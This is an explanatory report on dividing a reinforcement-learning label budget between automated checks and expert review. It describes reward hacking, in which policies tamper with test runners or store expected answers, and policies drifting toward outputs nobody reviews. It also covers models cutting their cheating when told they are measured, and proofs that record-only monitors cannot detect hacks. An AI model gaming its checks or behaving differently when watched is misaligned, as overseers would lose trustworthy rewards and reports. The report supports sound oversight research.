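# Splitting a Label Budget Between Automated Checks and Expert Review When the Model in Training Adapts

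## Cheap checks, expert review and a policy in training

After a language model has learnt from raw text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, each output gets a score, and an optimiser makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores can come from an automated check, such as a set of tests run on a program, or from an expert who reads the program closely. The automated check costs almost nothing but makes more mistakes than the expert, who can cost thousands of times as much. A developer with a fixed budget has to decide how much of each to buy and which outputs the experts should read.

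Researchers call the model in training the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output for a given prompt. A screen is any cheap automated check on the policy's outputs, such as a test suite, a model that predicts human ratings, an AI judge or a lie detector. An expert label is a more expensive and more reliable verdict on one output or a pair of outputs, from a skilled person or a strong automated verifier standing in for one.

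Suppose a developer's policy produces 10,000 outputs in each round of training. An automated check costs 1 cent, an expert label costs $20, and the label budget for both is $6,100 a round. Running the automated check on every output costs $100, which leaves $6,000 for 300 expert labels, enough for 3% of the outputs. Expert labels for all 10,000 would cost $200,000.

These prices are plausible. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, Lambert (2025) puts human preference data at about 1 dollar or more per item, sometimes above 10 dollars a prompt, and a judgement from an AI model at under 1 cent. An expert who must work through a long program would probably cost more than someone comparing two chat replies. At such prices, dropping the screen altogether would pay for only five more expert labels, so the outcome depends almost entirely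 on how the developer allocates the 300 expert labels.

### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps in its basic form. First, the developer trains a language model to follow instructions. People then compare pairs of outputs for the same prompt and pick the better one, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and the optimiser updates the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

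The usual reward model gives an output y to a prompt x a single number, r(x, y), and turns differences between these numbers into predicted choices by the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If two outputs have equal scores, the model predicts that people will prefer each one half the time. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95%. Fitting the model means choosing the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. According to Lambert, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, and another 31,000 for the reinforcement learning that followed. During reinforcement learning, the reward model supplies all the scores, including those for kinds of output that no person compared.

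Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a checking program instead of a reward model. In Lambert's example, a prompt asks for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. An output earns a reward of 1 if it passes all three tests and 0 otherwise, though some developers give partial credit. But a function that merely stored those three answers would also earn 1. It would be an accepted error, which is an output that the screen accepts and an expert would reject. Several papers call such an output a hack, and reward hacking is training that raises the measured reward while true performance falls.

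Lambert writes that most RLVR work on mathematics and code does without a learned reward model because models are robust to over-optimisation there, meaning that they seldom learn to exploit flaws in the score. How far that holds depends on the quality of the tests. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, trained policies in two programming environments with weak tests. In one, the policy learnt to define its own version of the function that runs the tests, which the grader then executed. In the other, it replaced the target number in its solution file with the result of its own arithmetic. After 80 training steps in the first environment and 32 in the second, about a quarter of all outputs were wrong but accepted by the grader. Both environments come from earlier research on reward hacking and have known loopholes, so the results are evidence of how quickly a policy can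 find a loophole but provide little evidence of how common loopholes are.

The reward curve does not reveal this hacking. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small simulation where a neural network picks a single response and receives the verifier's reward for it. The hacked share started at 0.3 and rose with the verifier's acceptance rate, while correctness eventually fell, so a developer watching only the acceptance rate would have seen steady progress.

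### What a single reward does

An output's reward moves the policy only by comparison with other rewards. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the policy answers each prompt several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. The advantage of output i is its reward minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)

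where G is the number of outputs in the group. A positive advantage makes the output more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect. The standard version also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every output passes or nearly every output fails, and some variants leave the division out for that reason.

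Suppose two of the eight outputs in a group pass the tests and get a reward of 1, while the other six fail and get 0. The average reward is 0.25, so each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. (Dividing by the standard deviation turns these into about +1.62 and −0.54.) If six had passed instead, each pass would have an advantage of only +0.25. If all eight had passed, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. If one of the two passes in the original group is an accepted error, it still has an advantage of +0.75, the same as the correct answer, and honest attempts that failed the tests become less likely. An expert label that changes one reward also changes the average, and therefore the advantage of every other output in the group.

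Most RLHF training, and some RLVR training, adds a brake. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. The optimiser then maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

KL here stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own outputs of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. The number β sets the strength of the brake. For any reward this objective has an exact best policy, which Lambert derives:

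best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

To apply the formula to a flawed screen, suppose that 70% of the reference model's outputs are rejected, 25% are correct and 5% are accepted errors, with a reward of 1 for anything the screen accepts. With β = 1, the best policy produces 46% rejected outputs, 45% correct ones and 9% accepted errors. With a weaker KL penalty, β = 0.25, the figures are 4%, 80% and 16%. The weaker penalty thus yields many more correct outputs, but also more than triples the accepted errors relative to the reference model. There is still one accepted error for every five correct outputs, because both receive the same reward and the penalty does not depend on correctness. Actual training moves by gradient steps and stops short of the exact optimum, so it may not preserve even that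 ratio; in the simulation from *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the ratio got worse. Some training also omits the KL penalty entirely, as Li and colleagues did in one of their two environments, following its original settings.

### Fresh outputs and stored ones

GRPO is an on-policy method, meaning that it learns from outputs the current version of the policy has just generated. In practice these outputs can be slightly out of date, because developers often take several gradient steps on one batch or let generation lag a little behind training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is off-policy by default. It trains on a stored set of preference pairs, so it generates nothing during training, and it needs no separate reward model. For each pair, it widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, both measured relative to a reference model. The stored outputs may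 come from an older version of the policy or from another model. Some variants of DPO draw fresh pairs from the current policy.

When a developer runs DPO on stored pairs, expert labels affect what the policy learns but leave the pool of pairs unchanged. Under GRPO, the policy trained in this round writes the next round's 10,000 outputs, so the expert labels bought today help determine what there will be to label later. Adaptation is a change in the policy's outputs that would not have happened under a different screen or a different way of choosing outputs for review. It requires no intention from the model and can happen in several ways.

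### What the screen is for

A screen can supply the reward, determine which outputs the experts see, or do both. It supplies the reward when, for example, unit tests score all 10,000 outputs and the developer picks 300 at random for the experts. It determines what the experts see when, for example, a lie detector (a program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity) flags outputs for human reviewers, whose verdicts then set the reward. Li and colleagues use one screen for both. Their weak tests set every reward, and only outputs that pass those tests can go to the strong verifier for an audit, which is an expert check of an output that the screen has already judged.

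In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers each prompt several times, and the majority answer serves as a provisional answer key for computing rewards. Two small classifiers then estimate which of these keys are wrong, and which of the wrong ones are most worth replacing with a true answer.

The harm from a screen's mistakes depends on how the screen is used. When unit tests supply the reward, a wrong pass makes a bad output more likely. When a lie detector only picks outputs for review, no expert reads the lies it misses, and the harm depends on what reward unread outputs get. Using one screen for both jobs can compound the harm. If an AI judge sets the rewards and sends experts only the cases it is unsure of, a bad output that earns a confident pass gets the full reward and also escapes review. Wrongly rejecting good work is harmful too, because it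 trains the policy to stop producing it. Li and colleagues exclude this second kind of mistake by assuming that the weak tests accept everything the strong verifier would accept.

The selection rule determines which outputs get an expert label, and it can be poor even when the experts are excellent. If experts correctly labeled 300 outputs that the screen had already judged correctly, no rewards would change. The rule also does not determine whether the developer uses a label to replace the output's reward or to train a reward model that then scores thousands of other outputs.

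Expert labels are more reliable than automated checks, but they also contain errors. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, and AI feedback the reverse. Bias is probably worse for a policy in training, because random errors tend to cancel over many labels, whereas the policy can learn to exploit a consistent error.

### The problem in 2016 and its current form

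Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) illustrated the difficulty in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with an office-cleaning robot. The designers want a robot whose work would please a user who inspected it carefully for a few hours. Nobody can inspect every training run for hours, so the robot must learn mostly from signals that are quicker to check, such as whether the user looks happy on seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Amodei and colleagues called this problem, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective only rarely, scalable oversight. They suggested combining a few such evaluations with "frequent calls to an imperfect proxy".

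They also gave the problem a testable form, which they named semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of episodes but is evaluated on all of them. A baseline agent that ignores the unlabelled episodes learns very slowly, and the challenge is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label. In the random version, the agent sees rewards for randomly chosen episodes. In the active version, which they thought the most interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would be most useful for learning.

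Amodei and colleagues argued that an agent that must predict a sparse but reliable reward has a reason to keep its proxy signals accurate. For example, it would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because that would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. This argument assumes that the agent treats the proxy as evidence about the reward. In much current training, the proxy is the reward unless an expert overrules it, so the agent can gain reward by hiding the mess whenever no expert looks.

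The meaning of "scalable oversight" has since shifted. Bowman, Askell and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, use the term for the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. Their definition concerns what the supervisor is able to judge, while the 2016 definition concerns how often a supervisor with limited resources can do so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares the two definitions and reports no known work on how people could oversee AI output in bulk, such as the programs and test results that automated research would produce. Recent experiments on label budgets only partly fill this gap, because their "experts" are often programs or answer keys. For example, the strong verifier that Li and colleagues use for one of their environments is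 a fuller set of tests.

Wang and colleagues write the budget constraint in a form that is typical of current work. Training runs for T rounds with n prompts in each. In round t the developer chooses a set I_t of prompts and buys the true answer for each of them, while provisional answers supply the other rewards. The task is then:

choose I_1, …, I_T to maximise the performance of the best policy reached in any round,

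subject to (|I_1| + … + |I_T|) / (nT) ≤ p

where |I_t| is the number of labels bought in round t and p is the largest share of prompts that the developer can afford to label. The limit applies to the whole run, so the formula allows heavy spending in one round and light spending in another.

For the hypothetical developer, p is 0.03 and refers to outputs rather than prompts. This difference matters because one true answer to a mathematics problem can be used to score every attempt at it, while an expert's review of a program applies only to that program. Published budgets are also far larger, so a rule that works in those studies may not work at 3%. Wang and colleagues report their main results with labels for 20% of prompts, and Li and colleagues audit 28% of accepted outputs in one environment and 33% in the other.

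Two papers study a closely related but easier problem, in which labels are chosen from a dataset recorded in advance, so the data does not change with the policy. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) looks for the B labels that lead to the best final policy. It uses a fixed dataset to separate the value of a label from the question of which situations a changing policy would reach. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) also uses a recorded dataset, and proves a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound is the sum of a term that depends only on the dataset and a term that depends on how uncertain the reward model remains in the situations the best policy would visit. Labels cannot change the dataset, so the whole budget should go towards reducing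 that uncertainty.

That step fails in on-policy training, because the labels affect the outputs the policy later produces. Suppose that 1,000 of the invented developer's 10,000 outputs are accepted errors. If experts labelled 300 outputs at random, they would catch about 30 of these errors. The other 970 would keep their full reward, and the policy trained on those rewards would write the next 10,000 outputs. Which 300 outputs should the experts see, and does the answer change if the policy trains on the resulting rewards?

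## How a policy comes to depend on which outputs are reviewed

A policy can adapt to the rule that selects which outputs experts review, and a controlled comparison, which this report calls the swap test, would show whether it has. In this test, two copies of the same policy are trained with the same screen and the same number of expert labels, used in the same way, but with different selection rules. If the two final policies differ more than policies from repeated runs under one rule do, the policy has adapted to the rule.

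Suppose that in one round the invented developer's policy writes 2,400 correct programs, 7,000 that fail the tests and 600 accepted errors. Half of the accepted errors tamper with the test file, and half store the expected answers. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of every rewarded program by 1.5 relative to the unrewarded ones, and an error the experts catch earns no reward. If the experts read every program that touches the test file, then after five rounds the policy writes 108 tampering programs and 819 with stored answers. If they read every program with stored answers instead, it writes 819 tampering programs and 108 with stored answers. Both runs end with the same acceptance rate and the same number of correct programs. As the reviewed kind gets rarer, the experts use their spare labels on programs that failed the tests, which changes nothing. If they used all 300 labels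 on randomly chosen programs, they would catch only 3% of each kind of error, and each kind would grow to about 730.

Developers buy expert labels to change the policy, so adaptation is a problem only when it reduces the value of the labels they buy next under the same rule. In the example, the first rule still finds every tampering program after five rounds, but these programs now make up 12% of accepted errors, down from half.

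The published result closest to a swap test comes from Wang and colleagues' work on majority-vote answer keys. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty verifiers, reports that true labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when Wang and colleagues targeted the labels, but not when they chose the same number at random. This difference in outcome is adaptation. The result does not establish its cause, and at least three mechanisms could produce it.

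### Drift, amplification and avoidance

Drift means that the policy's outputs change, so old labels describe them poorly. In the example, the share of programs that fail the tests drops from 70% to 25%, so a reward model fitted to first-round labels would have learnt mostly from programs that the policy now rarely writes. Drift happens even when every reward is correct. It counts as adaptation only to the extent that the selection rule influences how the outputs change.

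Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of screens losing accuracy in this way. One verifier that judges answers without a reference solution correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but only 17% from strong ones, though this compared different models rather than stages of one training run. In a run that rewarded answers for matching the majority answer, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi call such a decline a hypothesis for screens that check against a trusted reference.

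Amplification means that rewarded accepted errors become more common, as the stored answers do in the example. It can start from a small share of hacking in the training data. In an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues that the survey describes, six models first learnt from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained hacking, and two of the models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. But amplification does not always happen. When Zhang trained a policy on programming tests with natural gaps, the wrong programs that passed raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but they did not become more common over 800 steps, and accuracy on held-out problems barely changed.

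Avoidance means that outputs shift towards kinds that are not reviewed. Stored answers spread in the example because the experts were reading something else, and tampering would have spread if the experts had switched. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows the same pressure in an experiment with a screen that rejected every correct answer written in English. One policy learnt to answer in Chinese, and another learnt to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify the language.

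None of this requires intent, although models can reason about their training. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, report that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considered, without prompting, how its actions might shape later models. They found this while reading transcripts of ordinary behavioural tests, and they guess that the habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about rewards during reinforcement learning. They discuss training updates in general and do not tie the reasoning to which outputs are reviewed.

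A model that can recognise a cue about oversight could also avoid review without further training. In a small test for *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. The rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's rate hardly changed. This is weak evidence that models avoid review, because the work took only a couple of days and the cue was about testing, not review.

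### Other ways for data to move

In ordinary distribution shift, the data changes for reasons outside the training loop, such as users starting to ask for programs in a new language. Both copies in a swap test would receive the same new requests, so the shift alone would not make their final policies diverge. Fresh labels are the usual remedy for this kind of shift, but they are less reliable for adaptation because collecting them under the same rule can change the outputs again.

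Performative prediction is more closely related. The term covers predictions that change what they predict, as when a bank's credit model leads applicants to close the accounts that lower their scores. The data then depends on the predictor's parameters, and a predictor is stable if it remains the best one for the data it produces. Adaptation has the same loop, but the part that responds is a policy that the developer trains, copies and can run again from the same starting point, whereas a bank cannot start the same applicants over with a second credit model. A selection rule also doesn't have to predict anything, since even a random rule shapes the policy.

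### When accepted errors outgrow correct answers

In the programming example, all rewarded outputs grew at the same rate. Under gradient training their growth rates can differ, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives the condition under which accepted errors grow faster than correct answers. The analysis assumes a fixed screen that never rejects a correct output, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the screen's acceptance rate in continuous time. Each output is correct (G), an accepted error (H, for hack) or rejected (N), with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N. The acceptance rate is p = p_G + p_H, and the accepted-error share is q = p_H / p.

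For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability. This is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make the group more likely as fast as possible. The accepted-error share grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when the direction that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct outputs. Suppose that longer programs pass the tests more often and that tampering programs are longer still. Training towards passing then increases both program length and tampering. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it limits accepted errors.

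The second term is hack bias, which is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so a larger share pushes the policy more strongly towards producing them, other things being equal. The gradients also change during training, so growth at one moment does not guarantee growth at the next.

A growing error share can coexist with improving correctness if acceptance rises fast enough. Correctness falls only when

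p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

that is, when the loss from a worsening mix exceeds the gain from accepting more outputs.

The smallest case has one prompt and three groups with one output each. Each output has its own adjustable score, and the policy converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax (each probability is proportional to e raised to the score). Leakage is then always −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the error share grows whenever accepted errors outnumber correct answers. The rates below are per unit of training time.

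| Correct / accepted error / rejected | Leakage + hack bias | Acceptance | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.2 / 0.2 | −1 + 0.50 | +0.0416 | +0.0432 | −0.0016 |
| 0.3 / 0.5 / 0.2 | −1 + 1.25 | +0.0392 | +0.0072 | +0.0320 |
| 0.2 / 0.6 / 0.2 | −1 + 1.50 | +0.0416 | −0.0016 | +0.0432 |

In the bottom row, reward rises while correctness falls. The gradient raises the correct output's score by 0.04 and the accepted error's by 0.12, and it lowers the rejected output's by 0.16. The average change, weighted by the three outputs' probabilities, is +0.048. The correct output's score rises by less than this average, so its probability drops.

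When a policy shares parameters across outputs, as real policies do, the rejected outputs matter too. In simulations that began with two-thirds of outputs accepted and 30% of those wrong, changing only the features of the rejected outputs set the initial leakage to +1, −1 or −3. Correctness began to fall early at +1 and later at −1, and did not fall at all at −3. A developer could not have predicted which outcome to expect from the initial number of accepted errors, because it was the same in all three cases.

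The paper also tests a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, with sampled outputs and ordinary optimiser steps. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The screen checked only the last pair, and every prompt contained a hint with a correct last pair and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, using only 320 outputs per run, acceptance had risen from 69.5% to 99.4% and correctness had fallen from 30.5% to 2.2%. This failure was easy to induce because the model had already seen demonstrations that copied the hint, but acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five runs.

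### What the screen's record cannot reveal

The top and bottom rows of the table have the same acceptance rate, rising at the same speed. They differ only in which accepted output is correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* turns this symmetry into three impossibility results, which rest on four premises:

1. Training uses the screen's verdicts and no other information about correctness.
2. The screen rejects no correct output. A labelling, meaning an assignment of "correct" or "wrong" to every possible output, is therefore consistent with the screen if it marks all rejected outputs wrong. It may mark accepted outputs either way.
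3. The prompts, the screen, the starting policy and the training procedure are the same whichever labelling is true.
4. A guarantee has to hold for every consistent labelling.

Two runs of the same training, each under a different consistent labelling but with the same random draws, begin with the same policy. They therefore draw the same prompt, sample the same output, get the same verdict and make the same update, and this repeats at every later step. More logging cannot distinguish the runs, because their complete records match, including all rewards, gradients and parameters.

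The first result is that any monitor that reads only the record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate. The same record is consistent with one labelling in which every accepted output is correct and another in which some are wrong, so the monitor is equally likely to raise an alarm in either case.

Suppose the developer knows that some accepted outputs are wrong and wants to identify them. If a labelling marks some accepted outputs correct and others wrong, reversing its label on every accepted output gives a second labelling that also marks some of them wrong and is also consistent with the screen. A monitor's verdict on a given accepted output is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its chance of a mistake is a half or more under at least one of them.

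The reversal also rules out lowering the total probability of errors without lowering that of correct outputs, even if the method does not identify each error. An update that removes errors under one labelling removes correct answers under the other, and randomising the method does not help. A KL penalty only bounds the change. If the average KL divergence from the reference model is K, the probability of accepted errors can differ from the reference model's by at most √(K/2). At K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points in either direction.

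In practice, Premise 1 is usually too strict. Anyone who reads a program that overwrites the test runner knows it is wrong, and a developer can build such knowledge into an automated check. Gupta and Joshi describe how inspecting 16 sample programs per task made it possible to predict where weak tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly accepted outputs. This is consistent with the theorem because the inspection supplied information from outside the record.

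Premise 4 requires protection against absurd labellings, including one in which tampering with the tests is correct and solving the problem is wrong. A fair objection is that a method can fail under that labelling and still be useful. But ruling the labelling out requires a belief about what correct work looks like, and that belief must come from outside the screen. The results are best read as limits on what a screen alone can guarantee, not as a forecast that every monitor will fail.

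Many screens violate premise 2 because they reject some correct outputs. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. Rule-based checkers accepted 86–93% of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35–58% of correct answers to general science questions. The impossibility results still hold, because allowing false rejections adds consistent labellings and removes none. The account of correctness is affected more, because total correctness now includes correct outputs that the screen rejects, so it can fall even while accepted errors decline. False rejections also make expert labels on rejected outputs useful, whereas under premise 2 those labels would have no value.

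If a rule picks 300 accepted outputs using only the screen's record, some labelling consistent with that record makes all 300 correct and places every error among the outputs the rule did not pick. Random selection finds errors in proportion to their number under every labelling, though at 3% it finds few. Expert labels supply the information missing from the screen's record.

### Random and systematic errors in a screen

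A policy's ability to exploit a screen's errors depends more on their pattern than on their number. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the prompt or output, such as a keyword or format. A policy can learn to exploit systematic errors, for example by producing or avoiding a keyword, but random errors have no such pattern to learn.

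Random errors mostly weaken the training signal. Let a be the chance that the screen accepts a wrong output, b the chance that it rejects a correct one, and c equal 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Then

expected reward = a + (1 − a − b) × c

Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant a, so the advantage is multiplied by J = 1 − a − b. If a screen accepts half of all wrong outputs (a = 0.5) and rejects no correct ones (b = 0), J is 0.5, and the policy still learns in the right direction. At J = 0 it learns nothing, and below 0 it learns to favor wrong outputs. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantage but not its sign.

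Some policies tolerate a lot of random error. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, compared with 75.85% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. At that rate J = 0.4, so learning should only have slowed.

Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic errors directly. Their policies, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, learnt to add and subtract decimal numbers. An exact checker exists for this task, so the researchers could insert one chosen error pattern at a time and still measure true correctness. Each of the 500 training steps used 256 outputs, four per question. Afterwards each policy made 16 attempts at each of 500 new questions, with the following percentages correct:

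| What the screen got wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepted 50% of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejected correct answers in one common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepted wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepted anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
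| Accepted anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two keywords led to different failures. With "Certainly", the policy put the word in front of mostly correct working. Soon nearly every output earned the full reward, so all advantages went to zero and learning stopped. With "python", the policy began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and it lost the ability to do the sums. Repeats with three random seeds and a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

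To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, calculated with the true rewards, of the outputs that contain it. They trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the starting outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. Rewarding it taught the policy to repeat the prompt, and final correctness was 2%. "Let me verify" had about the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs. The policy stopped using it, and correctness reached 89%. With "To the result", which was common and had a positive conditional advantage, correctness stalled at 68%. A harmful trigger thus has to be frequent enough at the start for the policy to learn from the false reward faster than from the true one.

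The overall error rate is a poor predictor of such outcomes. When the researchers kept only half the band of accepted near misses, either the half above the true value or the half below it, the screen made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo3-7B.

Rewarding the trigger less often did help. When the screen accepted wrong "python" outputs 80% of the time instead of always, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the word and learnt almost as well as with a clean screen. A random audit that cancels the reward for each error it catches also reduces how often the trigger is rewarded, but at the invented developer's audit rate of 3%, an accepted error would keep its reward 97% of the time. To deter the use of a trigger like "python", the developer would need many more labels or a penalty larger than the lost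 reward.

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty screen with the exact checker at regular intervals. Doing this at every tenth step largely eliminated the plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required it at every second step. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but learnt to combine it with correct working. The faulty screen then rewarded every output, so all further learning came from the steps with the exact checker. Even one step in ten is more than three times the share of outputs that the hypothetical developer can review.

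These are planted errors in one arithmetic task, and Zhang's result on natural gaps in programming tests is a warning against assuming that policies exploit every systematic error. But the distinction also applies to review, because the selection rule changes the pattern of the errors that remain. If the screen accepts a wrong output y with probability e(y), and experts audit it, once accepted, with probability a(y), its chance of keeping an undeserved reward is

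e(y) × (1 − a(y))

Random audits give every output the same a(y), so they lower the whole pattern by the same proportion. Suppose instead that the experts read only programs longer than 200 lines. The wrong programs that keep their reward are then the short ones the screen accepts, so shortness becomes a trigger even if the screen's own errors are random.

Whether the policy would learn to use that trigger depends on how easily its outputs can meet the condition. Egashira and colleagues tested screens that accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a set band. The policies exploited most bands poorly, and the share of wrong answers accepted usually stayed below 0.3. It rose to around 0.5 in some settings, mostly with wider bands, and training suffered more when the band lay near the policy's usual length. A rule that leaves every program under 200 lines unread sets a very wide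 band, and many policies would already be writing programs that fall within it.

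## The best split of the budget if the policy did not change

If the policy's outputs did not depend on the selection rule, choosing 300 of them for expert review would be an ordinary survey sampling problem, with solutions dating back to the 1930s. The best choice depends on what the labels are for, so a developer estimating the share of correct outputs should spread the labels differently from one collecting examples to train a reward model.

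### Dividing 300 labels between two groups

Suppose the invented developer's screen attaches a confidence score to each verdict. In one round, 9,000 outputs get a high score, and the screen misjudges 1% of them. The other 1,000 get a low score, and the screen misjudges 20% of them. That makes 90 errors in the high-score group and 200 in the low-score group, or 2.9% of all outputs. Suppose also that the screen errs only by accepting incorrect outputs, so the share of correct outputs is the acceptance rate minus the error rate. The developer knows the two groups' error rates roughly from earlier reviews and wants to estimate the overall error rate as precisely as 300 expert labels allow.

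If experts review n_h randomly chosen outputs from each group h, the overall estimate is the average of the two estimated error rates, weighted by group size. Its variance is

variance = sum over groups of W_h² × S_h² / n_h

where W_h is the group's share of all outputs and S_h is the standard deviation of the errors within it, which is √(p_h(1 − p_h)) for an error rate of p_h. One more label in a group lowers the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². As long as this reduction is larger in one group than in the other, moving a label there helps. At the best split the reductions are equal, which means that

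n_h is proportional to W_h × S_h

Jerzy Neyman published this rule in 1934, and statisticians call it Neyman allocation. In the example, W × S is 0.9 × 0.0995 ≈ 0.090 for the confident outputs and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.040 for the unsure ones, so the confident outputs get 207 labels and the unsure ones 93. The standard error of the estimate is then 0.75 percentage points. If the 300 labels were spread at random over all outputs, it would be 0.97, and reaching 0.75 would take about 500 labels.

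Two thirds of the labels go to the confident group, where the screen is nearly always right, because that group is nine times as large. A mistake of one point in its estimated error rate shifts the overall estimate by 0.9 points, against 0.1 points for the unsure group. A more intuitive rule would allocate labels in proportion to the number of errors expected in each group, 90 to 200, which gives almost the reverse split, 93 confident and 207 unsure. That split finds more errors than random sampling does, but it estimates the overall error rate no more precisely, with a standard error of 0.97 points either way. The standard errors match because, if n_h = n × W_h p_h / p, where p is the overall error rate, the variance formula reduces to p(1 − p)/n however the groups are drawn, and that is the variance of a simple random sample.

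### Combining the screen's verdicts with expert corrections

Neyman allocation needs a few distinct groups. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give each item its own probability of review instead. In the terms used here, let s_i be the screen's verdict on output i (1 for accept, 0 for reject), y_i the expert's verdict, and a_i the audit probability. Let ξ_i be 1 if the audit takes place and 0 if it does not. The estimated share of correct outputs is

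estimate = (1/n) × sum over outputs of [ s_i + (y_i − s_i) × ξ_i / a_i ]

Experts don't read most outputs, so the formula uses only the screen's verdict for those. When an expert reads an output and disagrees with the screen, the formula multiplies the correction by 1/a_i, where a_i is the output's audit probability. For example, if an expert catches an incorrect output that the screen accepted, and its audit probability was 10%, the formula subtracts ten from the number of correct outputs. The subtraction accounts for that output and nine similar ones that nobody read. This method is called inverse-probability weighting.

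The estimate is unbiased because ξ_i/a_i averages exactly 1 over the random choice of audits, so each output contributes on average s_i + (y_i − s_i) = y_i. This holds even if the confidence score is poor, because the score affects only a_i, which cancels. It does require the developer to know every a_i, and none of them can be zero. If some outputs have no chance of review, the estimate relies on the screen alone for those outputs and includes all the screen's errors on them.

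A poor score does raise the variance, which Zrnic and Candès show to be

(1/n) × [ variance of y + average of (y − s)² × (1/a − 1) ]

Only the second term depends on the audits. For a fixed number of labels, it is smallest when the audit probability is proportional to the screen's root mean squared error. With yes-or-no verdicts, the squared error is either 1 or 0, so the best audit probability is proportional to the square root of the error rate. In the example, the best audit probability is 2.2% for confident outputs and 10.0% for unsure ones, or about 200 and 100 labels. This split differs slightly from Neyman's because his method estimates each group's average from scratch, while this one measures differences from the screen's verdict.

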